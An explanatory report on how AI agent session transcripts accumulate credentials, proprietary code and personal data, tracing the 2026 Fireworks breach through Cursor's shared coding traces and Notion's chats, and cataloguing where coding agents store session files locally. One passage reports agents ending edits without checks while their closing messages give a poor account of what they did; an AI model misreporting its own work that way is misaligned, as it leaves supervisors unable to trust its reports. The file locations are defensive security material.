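# Agent session transcripts as sensitive records: leaks, redaction, retention and access

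## What an agent session transcript contains and who keeps a copy

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, querying databases, searching the web or operating a browser. An agent session transcript is the stored record of one run. It contains the instructions the agent started with, the messages the model produced, the actions it requested and the text those actions returned. Companies also call it a trace, a trajectory or a session log. Most of the published evidence on these transcripts comes from coding agents, but agents that handle email, bookings or customer accounts produce the same kind of record.

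Transcripts raise security and privacy problems because they combine material that an organisation would normally keep apart, and because several companies may hold copies of the same session. The 2026 breach at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, drew attention to coding traces that Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, had shared. Organisations that use agents now have to decide how long to keep transcripts, who may read them, and what must happen before a transcript goes to another company.

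### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A second program, often called the harness, carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, the permissions in force and the current folder, followed by the user's request. It sends the prompt to the provider's servers. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as reading a file. The harness carries out the action, appends the output, called the tool result, to the prompt, and sends the whole text again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

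In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model replies with a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, then adds the command and the file's text to the history as separate entries. Every later request in the session includes both.

The total number of tokens sent therefore grows faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds about k tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), the nth request carries roughly nk tokens, and the first n requests together carry about kn(n+1)/2. A session of 20 rounds, each adding 2,000 tokens, sends 420,000 tokens in total. If the third tool result in that session contains a password, each of the 17 later requests sends it to the provider again. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, 994 prompts led to 3,738 model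 turns, and each prompt used an average of a million tokens. With fewer than four turns per prompt, most of those tokens must have come from sending long histories back to the model.

When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. This shrinks later requests but doesn't remove anything the provider has already received. Constantly resending the history has one privacy benefit. OpenAI's interface lets a program refer back to an earlier response instead of sending it again, but then OpenAI has to store the conversation. Codex avoids that option, Bolin explains, partly to support customers with zero data retention, which is a provider's promise not to store prompts and outputs after answering.

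### What the tools bring in

A chat log consists mostly of what a person typed or pasted and what the model wrote in reply, but an agent's transcript can consist mostly of tool results. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of transcripts from agents that develop research ideas, tool results make up 74.9% of the 163,057 messages and 76.5% of all characters, while users wrote 0.7% of the messages. These proportions may be extreme because research agents read a great deal, but *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real users' sessions with several current models, where tool results took the largest share of the text and kept growing. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions with 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or close to nine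 calls per prompt. More than 45% of those calls are shell commands, whose output is often hard to predict.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lists a machine's active processes while debugging a running experiment. One entry shows the full command that started the experiment, including an access key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The key enters the transcript even though nobody typed it into the session or asked to see it. Configuration files and customer records enter transcripts in the same way. An agent that operates a graphical desktop works from screenshots, so the transcript also includes whatever else is open on the screen.

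An agent may read far more than it mentions in its final answer. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of 1,182 test cases, therefore audits both what agents acquire through their tools and what they say, using a log of every tool call with its arguments and return value.

Secrets also spread within a transcript. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched 45 coding sessions from one Intel employee's workstation and found credential-like strings in 1,326 records across 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts; 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments of its tool calls, because agents repeat secrets and pass them into commands. These are pattern matches on one person's files, and only 208 of them were high-confidence tokens (five distinct ones), so they don't establish a general leak rate. They do suggest that telling staff not to type passwords into prompts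 would solve only a small part of the problem.

### Five copies of one connection string

In an invented example, a developer at a firm that makes appointment software for clinics types, "The nightly import stopped. Find out why." The agent prints the import job's settings, which include a connection string with everything a program needs to reach a database: `postgres://import_job:PASSWORD@db2.internal:5432/appointments`, with the real password in place of `PASSWORD`. The agent uses the string to connect and retrieves the ten rows that failed, including patients' names and the reasons for their visits. It then reads the firm's import script and corrects how it handles dates. The developer sees a short closing message about a date format.

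The string is now in a session file on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, the program writes anything that passes through a tool to a plaintext transcript, including any credential that a command prints. Only the operating system's file permissions protect the transcript, so the developer, an administrator, or any malicious program running under the developer's account can read it. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, but it keeps sessions from the desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit.

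A second copy went to the model's provider with the next request, and any employees and automated systems the provider authorises can read it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps business customers' data for 30 days. It keeps consumers' data for 30 days or, if they allow training on it, five years. Zero data retention normally prevents this copy, but Anthropic's *Zero data retention* lists exceptions. The company may keep a session for up to two years if it flags a policy violation, and it requires retention by default for its Fable 5 models. Users can also send Anthropic a transcript themselves. It keeps transcripts sent through the feedback command for five years and those uploaded after a satisfaction survey for up to six months. Before the survey upload, Claude Code removes known key and token patterns but leaves source code and file contents unchanged. A password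 that somebody made up may not match any known pattern. If the firm reaches the model through a cloud platform or another company's coding tool, that intermediary may also hold a copy.

Many firms also send records of agent activity to a monitoring service, where engineers watch for errors and costs. The settings determine whether those records include the connection string. By default, Anthropic exports only structural data from its agents, such as durations and tool names, and it advises customers to leave content out unless they have approved the receiving system to store it. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes the switches that add content. One adds the output of commands, which would include the string. Another adds the commands themselves, which would also include it, because the agent put the string into a command to connect. A third exports the entire conversation history. OpenTelemetry's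 *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, also makes message content optional, but its field for chat history holds user messages, tool calls and tool results together. But the standard setup from LangWatch, a monitoring company, turns on four content settings in Claude Code, "because the content is what makes a trace worth reading". Everyone at the firm with a dashboard login can then see the string, as can the vendor's staff where their access rules permit it.

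A fourth copy may be kept for training, since records of real work are also good material for the next model. *TrajLong* (2026) uses data from agents carrying out real users' software development and office tasks. It screens for passwords, keys and database connection strings, and discards whole transcripts that contain prominent company names or involve internal documents. Without such screening, a data store would keep a connection string for as long as the dataset lasts, and research staff, contractors and any partner company that receives the data could see it.

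The fifth copy exists only if the developer makes it, for example by creating a link to the session to get a colleague's help. If the link needs no login, anyone who obtains it can read the session. Other developers publish their sessions on purpose. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from people who installed a tool that logs each session next to the project's code, and who then pushed those logs to public repositories. The researchers removed credentials and personal details before releasing their dataset, but this did not change the original repositories.

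Deleting one of these copies does not delete the others. For example, Claude Code has a command that clears a project's local transcripts, but it does not delete the copies on the provider's servers or in the monitoring service. The holders' legal duties also differ, because EU data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf.

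### Four kinds of sensitive content

The password in the string is a credential, a piece of text that grants access to a system. API keys and tokens are also credentials. Anyone who has the password and can reach the server can read the appointments database and perhaps alter it. The firm can respond by rotating the password, which means revoking it and issuing a new one. The password in all five copies then stops working. But somebody has to notice the leak first, and rotation does not recover data that an intruder has already copied.

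The import script is proprietary code, and the agent's steps in repairing it may also contain know-how. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of agents' execution traces, lists proprietary logic among the things such traces could expose. The harm is commercial. A firm cannot revoke what a competitor has learned from the code as it can revoke a password, although a court may forbid the code's use and old code loses value.

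The patients whose records are exposed took no part in the session and may never learn that it happened. They may face embarrassment, discrimination or fraud, and they cannot replace their medical history. A transcript can also reveal personal data without containing any database rows. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) studies tool calls and their responses, rather than the conversation, as a source of information about the user's personal attributes.

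The remaining details describe the firm's systems: the server's internal name, the port, the database name and the folder layout. In *Blacklight*, Kramer (2026) presents a toolkit for authorised security testing and argues that session files are valuable to an intruder even when they contain no passwords. They can reveal internal addresses, deployment procedures, active projects and what the user was trying to do, so an intruder can choose a target before doing anything that might raise an alarm. A firm can rename servers and close off routes between them, but this takes far more work than changing a password.

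A single line can fall under several of these headings. Xia and Park give the example of the file path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`. It doesn't grant access to anything, but it identifies a user and an organisation and suggests that someone called Bob is about to lose his job. They note that a credential scanner can miss such a path, and that a tool for cleaning up paths can miss a token inside a web address.

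### Reasons to keep transcripts and reasons to delete them

Engineers keep transcripts to work out which step of a long run caused a failure. For this they need the inputs and outputs of each step, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* treats as essential while warning about their contents. Security teams want an audit trail that ties each command to the person whose agent ran it. After a suspected intrusion, the transcript may be the only full account of what the agent read. Supervisors need evidence of what an agent did, because its closing message is a poor guide. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of the code-editing episodes in their 45 sessions ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Model developers want transcripts for training.

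These uses require different material for different lengths of time. An engineer usually debugs a failure within days. An investigation may begin months after the event, when a firm first hears of a breach. Training uses large quantities of full text and may go on for years. A firm that sets one retention period for all of these uses will end up keeping transcripts for as long as the longest use requires.

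But a deleted copy cannot leak, and each of the five copies above has its own readers and weaknesses. Keeping everything also does not guarantee accountability, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. The full log also exposes credentials and private records to developers and auditors who do not need them. The paper recommends limits on what logs may be used for, access by role, retention rules, and a way to extract the minimum evidence that a dispute requires. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measures this conflict by testing how useful exported traces are for diagnosing faults and whether they reveal the customer concerned.

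One compromise is an event log, which records each action with its time and outcome but leaves out the text the agent read or wrote. Khan and Kumar K S built one from their 45 sessions. It took up 20% of the space of the raw transcripts and contained no credential matches, and its design lets a supervisor see whether a check followed the last edit. For the clinic software firm, such a log would show that the agent successfully queried the appointments table. It would not show which ten patients' rows came back, which the firm would need to know if it had to warn those patients.

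## The 2026 Fireworks breach and the coding traces Cursor had shared

Fireworks runs openly available AI models for other companies and helps them train their own. Intruders got into its systems on two known occasions in October 2026. Within weeks, Cursor, the workplace software company Notion and the ride-hailing company Uber had each traced a theft of data to Fireworks. In Cursor's case, an attacker copied old coding sessions that Cursor had shared with Fireworks, found credentials in them that still worked, and used those to enter Cursor's business software. On 29 October the attacker put malware on the marketplace that Cursor's users install extensions from.

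Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in reassuring customers and limiting their legal liability. The dates below come from Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, a Notion security advisory (2026), and a timeline in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compiled from the public notices.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that someone has misused its internal credentials. |
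| 7 October | An intruder uses the provider's credentials to read Uber's driver data. |
| 9 October | Fireworks notifies Uber, which cuts its data connections. |
| 23 October | A cloud company that hosts Fireworks's research machines has a security incident. |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks's development machines through that company. |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a malicious extension for about 11 hours. |
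| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen. |
| 2 to 9 November | Fireworks tells Notion in stages what the intruders took, and Notion warns its customers. |
| 9 November | Fireworks reports wider losses than it had in October. |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account of the attack. |

### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks at first said that an outsider had used internal credentials to read environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. As David explains, these variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which score a model's performance, in a limited number of customer accounts. They included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks had no evidence at that point that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or live requests.

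By 9 November, Fireworks had hired investigators from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and reported that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and unfinished models. It also disclosed the intrusion of 24 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the intruder had "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites an unnamed source who put the breach at tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data.

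Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, which means breaking into a company's account with an AI provider and reselling its access to the models. Bot Mutiny says in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) that it could not check this attribution. If it is right, the thieves were looking for access tokens and had good reason to search any coding sessions they found.

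Fireworks has not said how the intruder got its internal credentials, so outsiders can't tell which rule would have stopped the attack there. Its customers could still limit the damage by quickly rotating every key that Fireworks held. Uber cut its connections on the day Fireworks notified it, but the intruder had read Uber's data two days earlier.

### A read-only key to old sessions

Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a cloud storage bucket. The attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and used it to copy data from the bucket. The key was read-only, so it could not be used to alter or delete anything. The bucket held coding agent traces, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training models. They came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's prompts and code out of training.

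Cursor did not say which intrusion exposed the key. It may have been among the secrets that the intruder read in early October, or the attacker may have found it on the development machines on 24 October. The date affects how much replacing the key could have helped. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the breach (杨, 2026). If the key had already leaked by then, Cursor had 20 days to replace it before the malicious extension appeared, although a new key would have helped only if the attacker had not yet copied the bucket. If the key leaked on 24 October, Cursor had five days at most. Cursor deactivated the key after its own monitoring detected unauthorised activity, but it has not said when.

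A network restriction might have made the stolen key useless. The owner of a bucket can set it to accept a key only from certain addresses, such as those of the vendor's servers, so a thief who tries the key from anywhere else gets an error. David recommends this for every key a company gives a vendor, and Cursor says it has since extended such restrictions across its service providers where it could. But the restriction fails against an intruder inside the vendor's network, and on 24 October an intruder was running programs on Fireworks's own machines. Uber's alerts had a similar weakness, according to a legal complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). Uber had switched on alerts for the storage concerned, but none fired, because Fireworks had validated the credentials and the data moved along routes that Fireworks allowed, so the theft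 looked like the vendor's normal activity. A key that expires when the vendor's task ends would be safer in both situations, at least after the task is over.

A six-month retention limit would have removed most of the bucket's contents, leaving much less to steal. Even a trace from the last day of 2025 was 279 days old when Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October. Cursor could have deleted the shared copy and kept its own copy for training under tighter control. It is unknown whether Fireworks still needed the traces, but Cursor describes the storage as serving "historical offline analysis", which doesn't sound like work that required a standing connection to another company. A time limit might not have stopped the attack from going further, since the credentials that mattered may have been in the minority of newer traces.

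### From the traces to Cursor's business tools

A few of the traces contained unredacted credentials. The attacker started with these credentials and got into some of the online tools that Cursor uses to run its business. Cursor says the attacker took archived source code not used in production, customer support data and emails, usage figures and contact details, summaries of some coding agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to its support team.

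Cursor has not said whose credentials opened the tools. It mentions that the traces contained customers' API credentials, but a customer's key would not normally open Cursor's own support or sales software, while an employee's would. Software companies commonly use their own products, so the bucket may have included sessions by Cursor's staff. Alternatively, a firm that supplied one of the tools may have been a Cursor customer. If the credentials came from staff sessions, Cursor could have prevented this by leaving its employees' work out of anything it shared.

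Redacting the traces before sharing them would have stopped the attacker if it had caught every credential that still worked. Cursor did not say whether it had left these traces unfiltered or used a filter that missed some items. In a large collection, even one missed credential can be enough for a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bucket holds 100,000 traces and that each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a credential that opens something important. The chance that at least one trace does is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. A filter that removes nine in ten such credentials lowers this to roughly 10%. Deleting the oldest four-fifths of the traces, without filtering, lowers it to 18%. Doing both lowers it to about 2%. The real odds for Cursor's bucket are unknown, but combining an imperfect filter with a time limit reduces the risk more than either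 does alone.

Regular key rotation looks like the most reliable rule here, because it works even on credentials that no filter has found. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so the credentials that let the attacker in had probably been valid for more than nine months. If a company had replaced its keys every 90 days, the stolen ones would no longer have worked. Cursor could enforce that schedule for its own staff, but not for its customers, who get their keys from many other services. After the theft, it emailed the administrators of affected teams a list of keys to rotate and asked the services that had issued them to revoke them. Cursor had to search the traces for credentials to write that list. If it had run the same search before sharing the bucket, it could have warned customers while the keys were still safe.

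### The malicious extension

The attacker found another credential in the data taken from Cursor's internal systems and used it to reach Cursor's marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons for a code editor. The marketplace copies extensions from a public registry called Open VSX into a cache and serves them from there. The attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which lets developers use Claude Code inside the editor, directly in that cache. Open VSX never held the malicious version, and Cursor says the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product.

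Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, describes the payload as an attempted backdoor using SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. According to Cursor's initial notice, which Rojas quotes, the malicious copy was on the marketplace from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor warned people who had installed either tampered version, 2.1.312 or 2.1.313, that removing the extension might not be enough.

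By this stage, rules about transcripts could no longer help. The credential for the cache came from somewhere in Cursor's internal data, but Cursor has not said exactly where. Its remedies give some idea of what had been missing. It added scanning for secrets across all its code repositories, extended scanning to other internal data, and rotated every credential in use on its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. Routinely comparing the cached files with the originals on Open VSX might have caught the swap sooner, whatever credentials the attacker held. Cursor was already shipping its own application from a separate code hosting system, which the attacker never entered, so the official app and its updates stayed clean.

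### What Cursor's figures count

Cursor said that the exposed traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users and that less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. It gave the first figure for "users not using Privacy Mode", so the percentage could be a share of all users or only of those outside that mode. The customer figure is not simply a fraction of the user figure, because a customer may be a company with many users. Cursor did not give the totals behind either percentage, but 0.05% of a million users would be 500 people, and 0.01% of a million customers would be 100 customers.

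The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on the number of users who may have received the malicious build because they requested particular cached versions of the extension on 29 October. It isn't a count of infected computers. These users are a separate group and need not have had any session in the bucket. Someone who had used Privacy Mode from the start, and whose code Cursor had never shared, could have received the malware by updating the extension that morning.

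Cursor does not say how many people's support messages or contact details the attacker reached through its business tools, and describes that data only as "limited". The percentages therefore count only people who had traces or keys in the stolen data. They are a poor guide to how far the attacker got with those traces and keys, since a credential from a tiny share of sessions put thousands of other people at risk.

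### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion lost a less dangerous kind of transcript. It used Fireworks to classify people's conversations with its AI assistant for a feature called Insights, which shows customers how their own organisation uses AI. Notion also ran some open models through Fireworks, but the stolen data came from the classification work. The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared spaces where customers keep their documents.

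Notion said that for the vast majority of those workspaces, the chats had no label showing who had written them or where they came from, and contained no tool results. The lack of tool results probably did more to limit the damage, since they are how a password that nobody typed gets into a transcript. Notion told affected customers to rotate any credentials they had pasted into its assistant. Those customers might remember what they had pasted, but a Cursor user could hardly have listed everything the agent had read.

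Notion still worked out whose chats they were despite the missing labels, presumably by matching the text against its own records. It contacted the affected customers and offered each a way to review the exposed data inside their own workspace. A thief would have to rely on the names and details in the conversations, so whether such chats count as anonymous depends partly on who holds them. A later section covers this question.

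Notion learned what had happened in stages:

- On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that malicious actors had accessed a small set of data. Notion found that it was synthetic test data, with no customer material.
- By the morning of 3 November, Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks.
- On 4 November it deleted all its data in Fireworks's system.
- On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all.
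- On 8 November, Fireworks confirmed the final dataset.
- On 9 November, Notion wrote to the affected customers.

Those customers therefore learned of the breach at least 16 days after the last intrusion Fireworks has disclosed. Legal deadlines for such notices depend on what kind of data the thief took and when each company learned of the theft.

The deletion on 4 November protected the data only against later intruders. It did not remove every copy that Fireworks could reach, because Notion analysed a dataset that Fireworks supplied four days later. Fireworks may have kept that copy for the investigation, which would be sensible, but Notion's customers could not have known about it from the deletion alone. An earlier deletion deadline would have been more useful, because once a classification job has assigned each chat to a category, the feature needs only the categories and their counts,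 and the full text can be deleted. Notion has not said how long the chats had been stored.

### Why zero data retention did not protect the datasets

Fireworks had promised zero data retention for open models well before the breach, unless the customer opted in. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, lists this commitment in Fireworks's August privacy policy. After the breach, Fireworks said that three of its products, including live inference (running a model to answer requests as they arrive), retain no data by default. 杨 reports that the company had found no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from these products. However, the intruders took parts of customers' datasets, along with secrets and unfinished models.

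These statements are compatible because zero data retention covers only the text of live requests and answers. A customer who uploads a dataset is asking for storage, since a job has to read the data later, often more than once. The same text can be covered in one use and not in another. Notion's chats began as live exchanges between a person and a model, and a provider could have discarded each one on completion. When Notion collected them for classification, they became a dataset, and a promise about live requests no longer covered them.

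Cursor's traces were even further outside the promise. Cursor describes them as data "we stored and shared", and they were in a bucket to which Cursor had issued the key. Even if Fireworks had erased every live prompt within a second, the traces would have stayed in the bucket, because only Cursor's own retention rule could have removed them.

Fireworks drew the same distinction in its emergency measures. It suspended self-service upload and download of datasets for batch processing and training, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Its Training SDK, a toolkit that operates under zero data retention, remained available throughout. A provider can therefore truthfully say it offers zero data retention while still storing months of a customer's transcripts. It is more useful for customers to ask for a list of every place where the provider keeps or can read their files, with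 a deletion date for each.

### Legal action and what the companies have not disclosed

The lawsuit that followed the breach concerns driving licences, not agent transcripts. According to Uber's filings with state regulators, 149,346 people were affected (Lilly, 2026, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*). The stolen data included images of their licences, with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. On 17 November a former driver, Michal Komorski, sued Fireworks in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of those affected. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint alleges negligence and unjust enrichment, and seeks damages and a court order for better security. Fireworks is the only defendant. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiff's lawyers may obtain internal records that explain how the intruder first got in.

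Regulators' public records contain little about the transcripts so far. In California, an organisation that notifies more than 500 residents that their personal information was stolen must send the state a sample of the notice. The California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* lists no notices from Fireworks, Cursor or Notion reported from 12 November to 4 December, though any of them may have filed earlier, as Uber did. The requirement covers only personal information as defined in the statute, so a company that lost only source code and API keys might have nothing to file.

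It is also unclear whether one intrusion led to all the thefts. Each company points to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms a common cause. Uber's loss on 7 October is consistent with the credential misuse that Fireworks had found the day before. Notion has not tied its loss to either event, and Cursor has not said when its key was stolen or its bucket copied. If the traces were taken in early October, the attacker had about three weeks to search them, and a prompt warning to rotate every credential they contained might have prevented the attack on the marketplace. If they were taken on 24 October, the attacker had far less time, and the safeguards would have had to be in place already.

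Cursor does not say in its update how many of the 5,000 possible recipients ran the malicious extension or what the attacker took from their computers. Those computers may have held much more than source code, including Claude Code's own plaintext transcripts.

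## Session files left on developers' computers

Coding agents leave more than plaintext transcripts on a developer's computer. In August 2026 SpecterOps, a company that tests other organisations' security, released Blacklight, the toolkit in which Kramer catalogued the files left by Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI, a terminal agent. Kramer tried the toolkit on a Windows desktop and a MacBook at home, so the results, like the Intel researchers' count of credential-like strings in 45 sessions, come from one person's machines. They show what kinds of information the files can hold, but not how common it is in developers' files.

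### What the files reveal

The login files are the most direct risk. Codex's `auth.json` and Claude Code's `.credentials.json` may contain an access token, which lets a program act as the logged-in user, and a refresh token, which can be used to get a new access token when the old one expires. Someone who copies both may therefore be able to use the account for a long time. The same files can include the user's email address and identifiers for the user's organisation. Codex can keep its login in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords, instead of in a file, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, but this does not protect the transcripts.

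The remaining files describe the developer's work. Session indexes list names, times and message counts, so an intruder can see which projects are active. Settings files record which folders the agent treats as trusted, which commands it may run without asking, and which outside services it can reach, such as ticketing systems, databases and cloud accounts. Transcripts and saved plans show what the developer was trying to do.

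These details are more useful to an intruder in combination. At the clinic software firm in the earlier example, the index could show that the developer worked on the import job last night, the transcript could show that the job writes to the appointments database, and the settings could show whether the agent may run database commands without approval. Much of this information was already on developers' computers, scattered across browser profiles, command histories and cloud configuration files. Kramer argues that security teams understand those older files better than the agent's files and watch them more closely.

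### Where agents store sessions and when they delete them

In the table, `~` stands for the user's home folder. The locations come from Kramer and from the documentation of Anthropic, GitHub and Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) is another source for the Codex locations.

| Agent | Folder or file | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/` | One JSONL file per session |
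| Codex | `~/.codex/sessions/` | JSONL files in folders by date |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/chats/` | SQLite databases |
| Antigravity CLI | `~/.gemini/antigravity-cli/conversations/` | SQLite databases |
| Copilot CLI | `~/.copilot/session-state/` | A JSONL event log per session |
| Hermes | `~/.hermes/state.db` | SQLite database, with further files in `sessions/` |

JSONL is plain text with one record per line, and SQLite is a database in a single file that free tools can open. Neither format hides its contents, so protection depends on the file permissions. A listing in Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* shows a session file marked `-rw-------`, so its owner can read and change it but other ordinary users cannot. By contrast, Hermes before version 0.16.0 created a conversation database that any user of the same computer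 could read, according to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-53870* (2026).

Gemini CLI deletes sessions after 30 days by default, as Claude Code does, along with each session's plans, tool outputs and activity logs, according to Google's *Session management*. That default may not apply to Antigravity CLI's databases. Kramer gives no deletion periods for Antigravity or Cursor, so a firm that uses either should check the oldest files on its own machines. Codex has an archive command, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Session Archiving*, recommends running after automated jobs, but archived sessions remain available for review. GitHub's reference for the Copilot folder explains what users can safely delete by hand but gives no automatic deletion period.

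Claude Code's 30-day deletion default can leave some records in place. Classmethod found that Claude Code deletes old sessions when it starts up, so a developer who switches to another agent may leave the last month of sessions on the laptop indefinitely. Anthropic explains that Claude Code also pauses deletion when it can't safely determine the retention period, for example because a settings file is damaged. The Indonesian edition of the same documentation, Anthropic's *Jelajahi direktori .claude*, lists a separate file that the 30-day limit doesn't cover. It contains every prompt the user has typed, with times and project paths, and Claude Code normally keeps it until the user deletes it.

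### The Hermes request dumps

Hermes is an open-source agent from Nous Research. When a request to a model provider fails, Hermes saves the request to a file called a request dump so that a developer can diagnose the failure. The request includes an authorisation header, the line that contains the program's access token.

Hermes also lets users export a profile, a separate set of settings and data that someone might move to another computer. In October 2026, a notice on the project's issue tracker warned that these exports included request dumps with the authorisation header in readable form. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes technical notes, describes the notice. The exporter's list of files to leave out covered environment settings, login data, the state database, logs and session transcripts, but not the dumps. Foma checked its own installation and found seven dumps, each with a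 token that still worked.

Months before, an earlier report on the project's tracker, *Security Issue*, had warned that the dumps exposed API keys and full conversations, and had recommended omitting the header. A contributor, officialasishkumar, submitted code to do that in *fix*, but the proposal was still open in May 2026. The proposal refers to partially masked keys, whereas Foma found whole tokens, so the dumps may have become more dangerous in the meantime.

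Version 0.22 of Hermes scrubs exports but leaves the dumps on the computer unchanged. To show the risk, Foma planted a fake token in a test dump and ran a forensic program that reads the Hermes folder directly. The token appeared intact in the output. By 12 November, the project's main code also masked the header and redacted the rest of the request before writing a dump. This change doesn't affect older dumps, so users still have to delete them and rotate the tokens.

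An exclusion list covers only the files its author knew about. When another programmer adds a new kind of record, the exporter copies it without warning. A list of files to include is safer by default. An exporter that copied only settings and skills would have left out the dumps even if its author had never heard of them. If an inclusion list is too short, the user notices that something is missing and can ask for it.

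Deletion tools can fail in the same way. Claude Code's command for clearing a project leaves behind any memory snapshots made while troubleshooting, which Anthropic warns contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held. Claude Code also saved attached images inside `~/.claude` up to version 2.1.274, but later versions put them in a temporary folder elsewhere. After that update, a company script that cleaned only `~/.claude` would have missed every new image without reporting an error.

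### What defenders can monitor

Kramer advises security teams to start with an inventory. Blacklight includes queries for osquery, a program that lets administrators check files and settings across many computers. The queries collect each known file's owner, permissions, size and modification time without opening it, so the inventory doesn't create another copy of the transcripts. The inventory depends on a list of known locations, which Kramer expects to change, so the list can go out of date as the Hermes exclusion list did.

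Detecting theft is harder, because copying a file does not change it. On a Mac, osquery's standard file monitoring reports changes but doesn't show whether anyone has read a file. Another osquery method links file activity to the program responsible, but it needs a specially signed version of osquery and permission to access the whole disk. Windows can log reads as security event 4663 if an administrator has turned on auditing for the relevant folders. Linux can also report reads, but there may be a large number of reports. The agent itself opens these files constantly, so an alert is of little use unless it identifies the program that read the file.

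Kramer also suggests collecting account activity from the model providers, through services such as the OpenAI Compliance Platform and the Claude Compliance Activity Feed. These records might reveal someone using a stolen login, but not a program on the laptop copying a transcript.

### What each defence leaves exposed

Short retention limits how many sessions an intruder can find. Claude Code can be set to delete transcripts after as little as one day, and both Claude Code and Codex can run without saving them. But developers then can't resume or review old work, and some want to keep transcripts longer. Willison (2025), a developer with 379 MB of Claude Code logs, called the 30-day default "nasty" and published a setting that delays deletion for 274 years. A company that wants short retention therefore has to enforce it centrally, which Claude Code's managed settings allow.

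Shortening the retention period protects rarely printed credentials more than frequently printed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent prints a certain password at random times, on average once every 30 days. If the firm keeps transcripts for T days, the chance that they contain the password at a given moment is 1 − e^(−T/30), which is about 63% with 30-day retention, 21% with 7 days and 3% with one day. If the agent printed the password once a day on average, the chance would still be about 63% with one-day retention.

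Disk encryption protects session files if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off. After the developer logs in, the operating system decrypts the files for any program running under that account, including malware.

Running an agent under a separate operating system account, with files that only this account can read, keeps its transcripts away from malware in the developer's main account. It doesn't help if the malware arrives in the agent's account, for example in a package the agent installs. Profiles inside a single program are a weaker barrier than separate accounts. VulnCheck's *Hermes WebUI < 0.51.443* describes a flaw in a web interface for Hermes that let a logged-in user export sessions from other people's profiles, because the program did not check which profile was active before exporting them.

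Short-lived credentials make old transcripts less dangerous. A token that lasts an hour will have expired in last week's transcript, but a thief who copies the current session may still be able to use it. rud.is (2026) describes attackers' tools that test stolen AI keys within seconds of theft. A stolen refresh token may also let the thief obtain new tokens. Narrow permissions can help while a token is valid. In the incident that rud.is examined, the cloud service rejected calls to its AI models because the account role in use lacked permission to make them. Neither short lifetimes nor narrow permissions protect the source code or patients' names in the same file.

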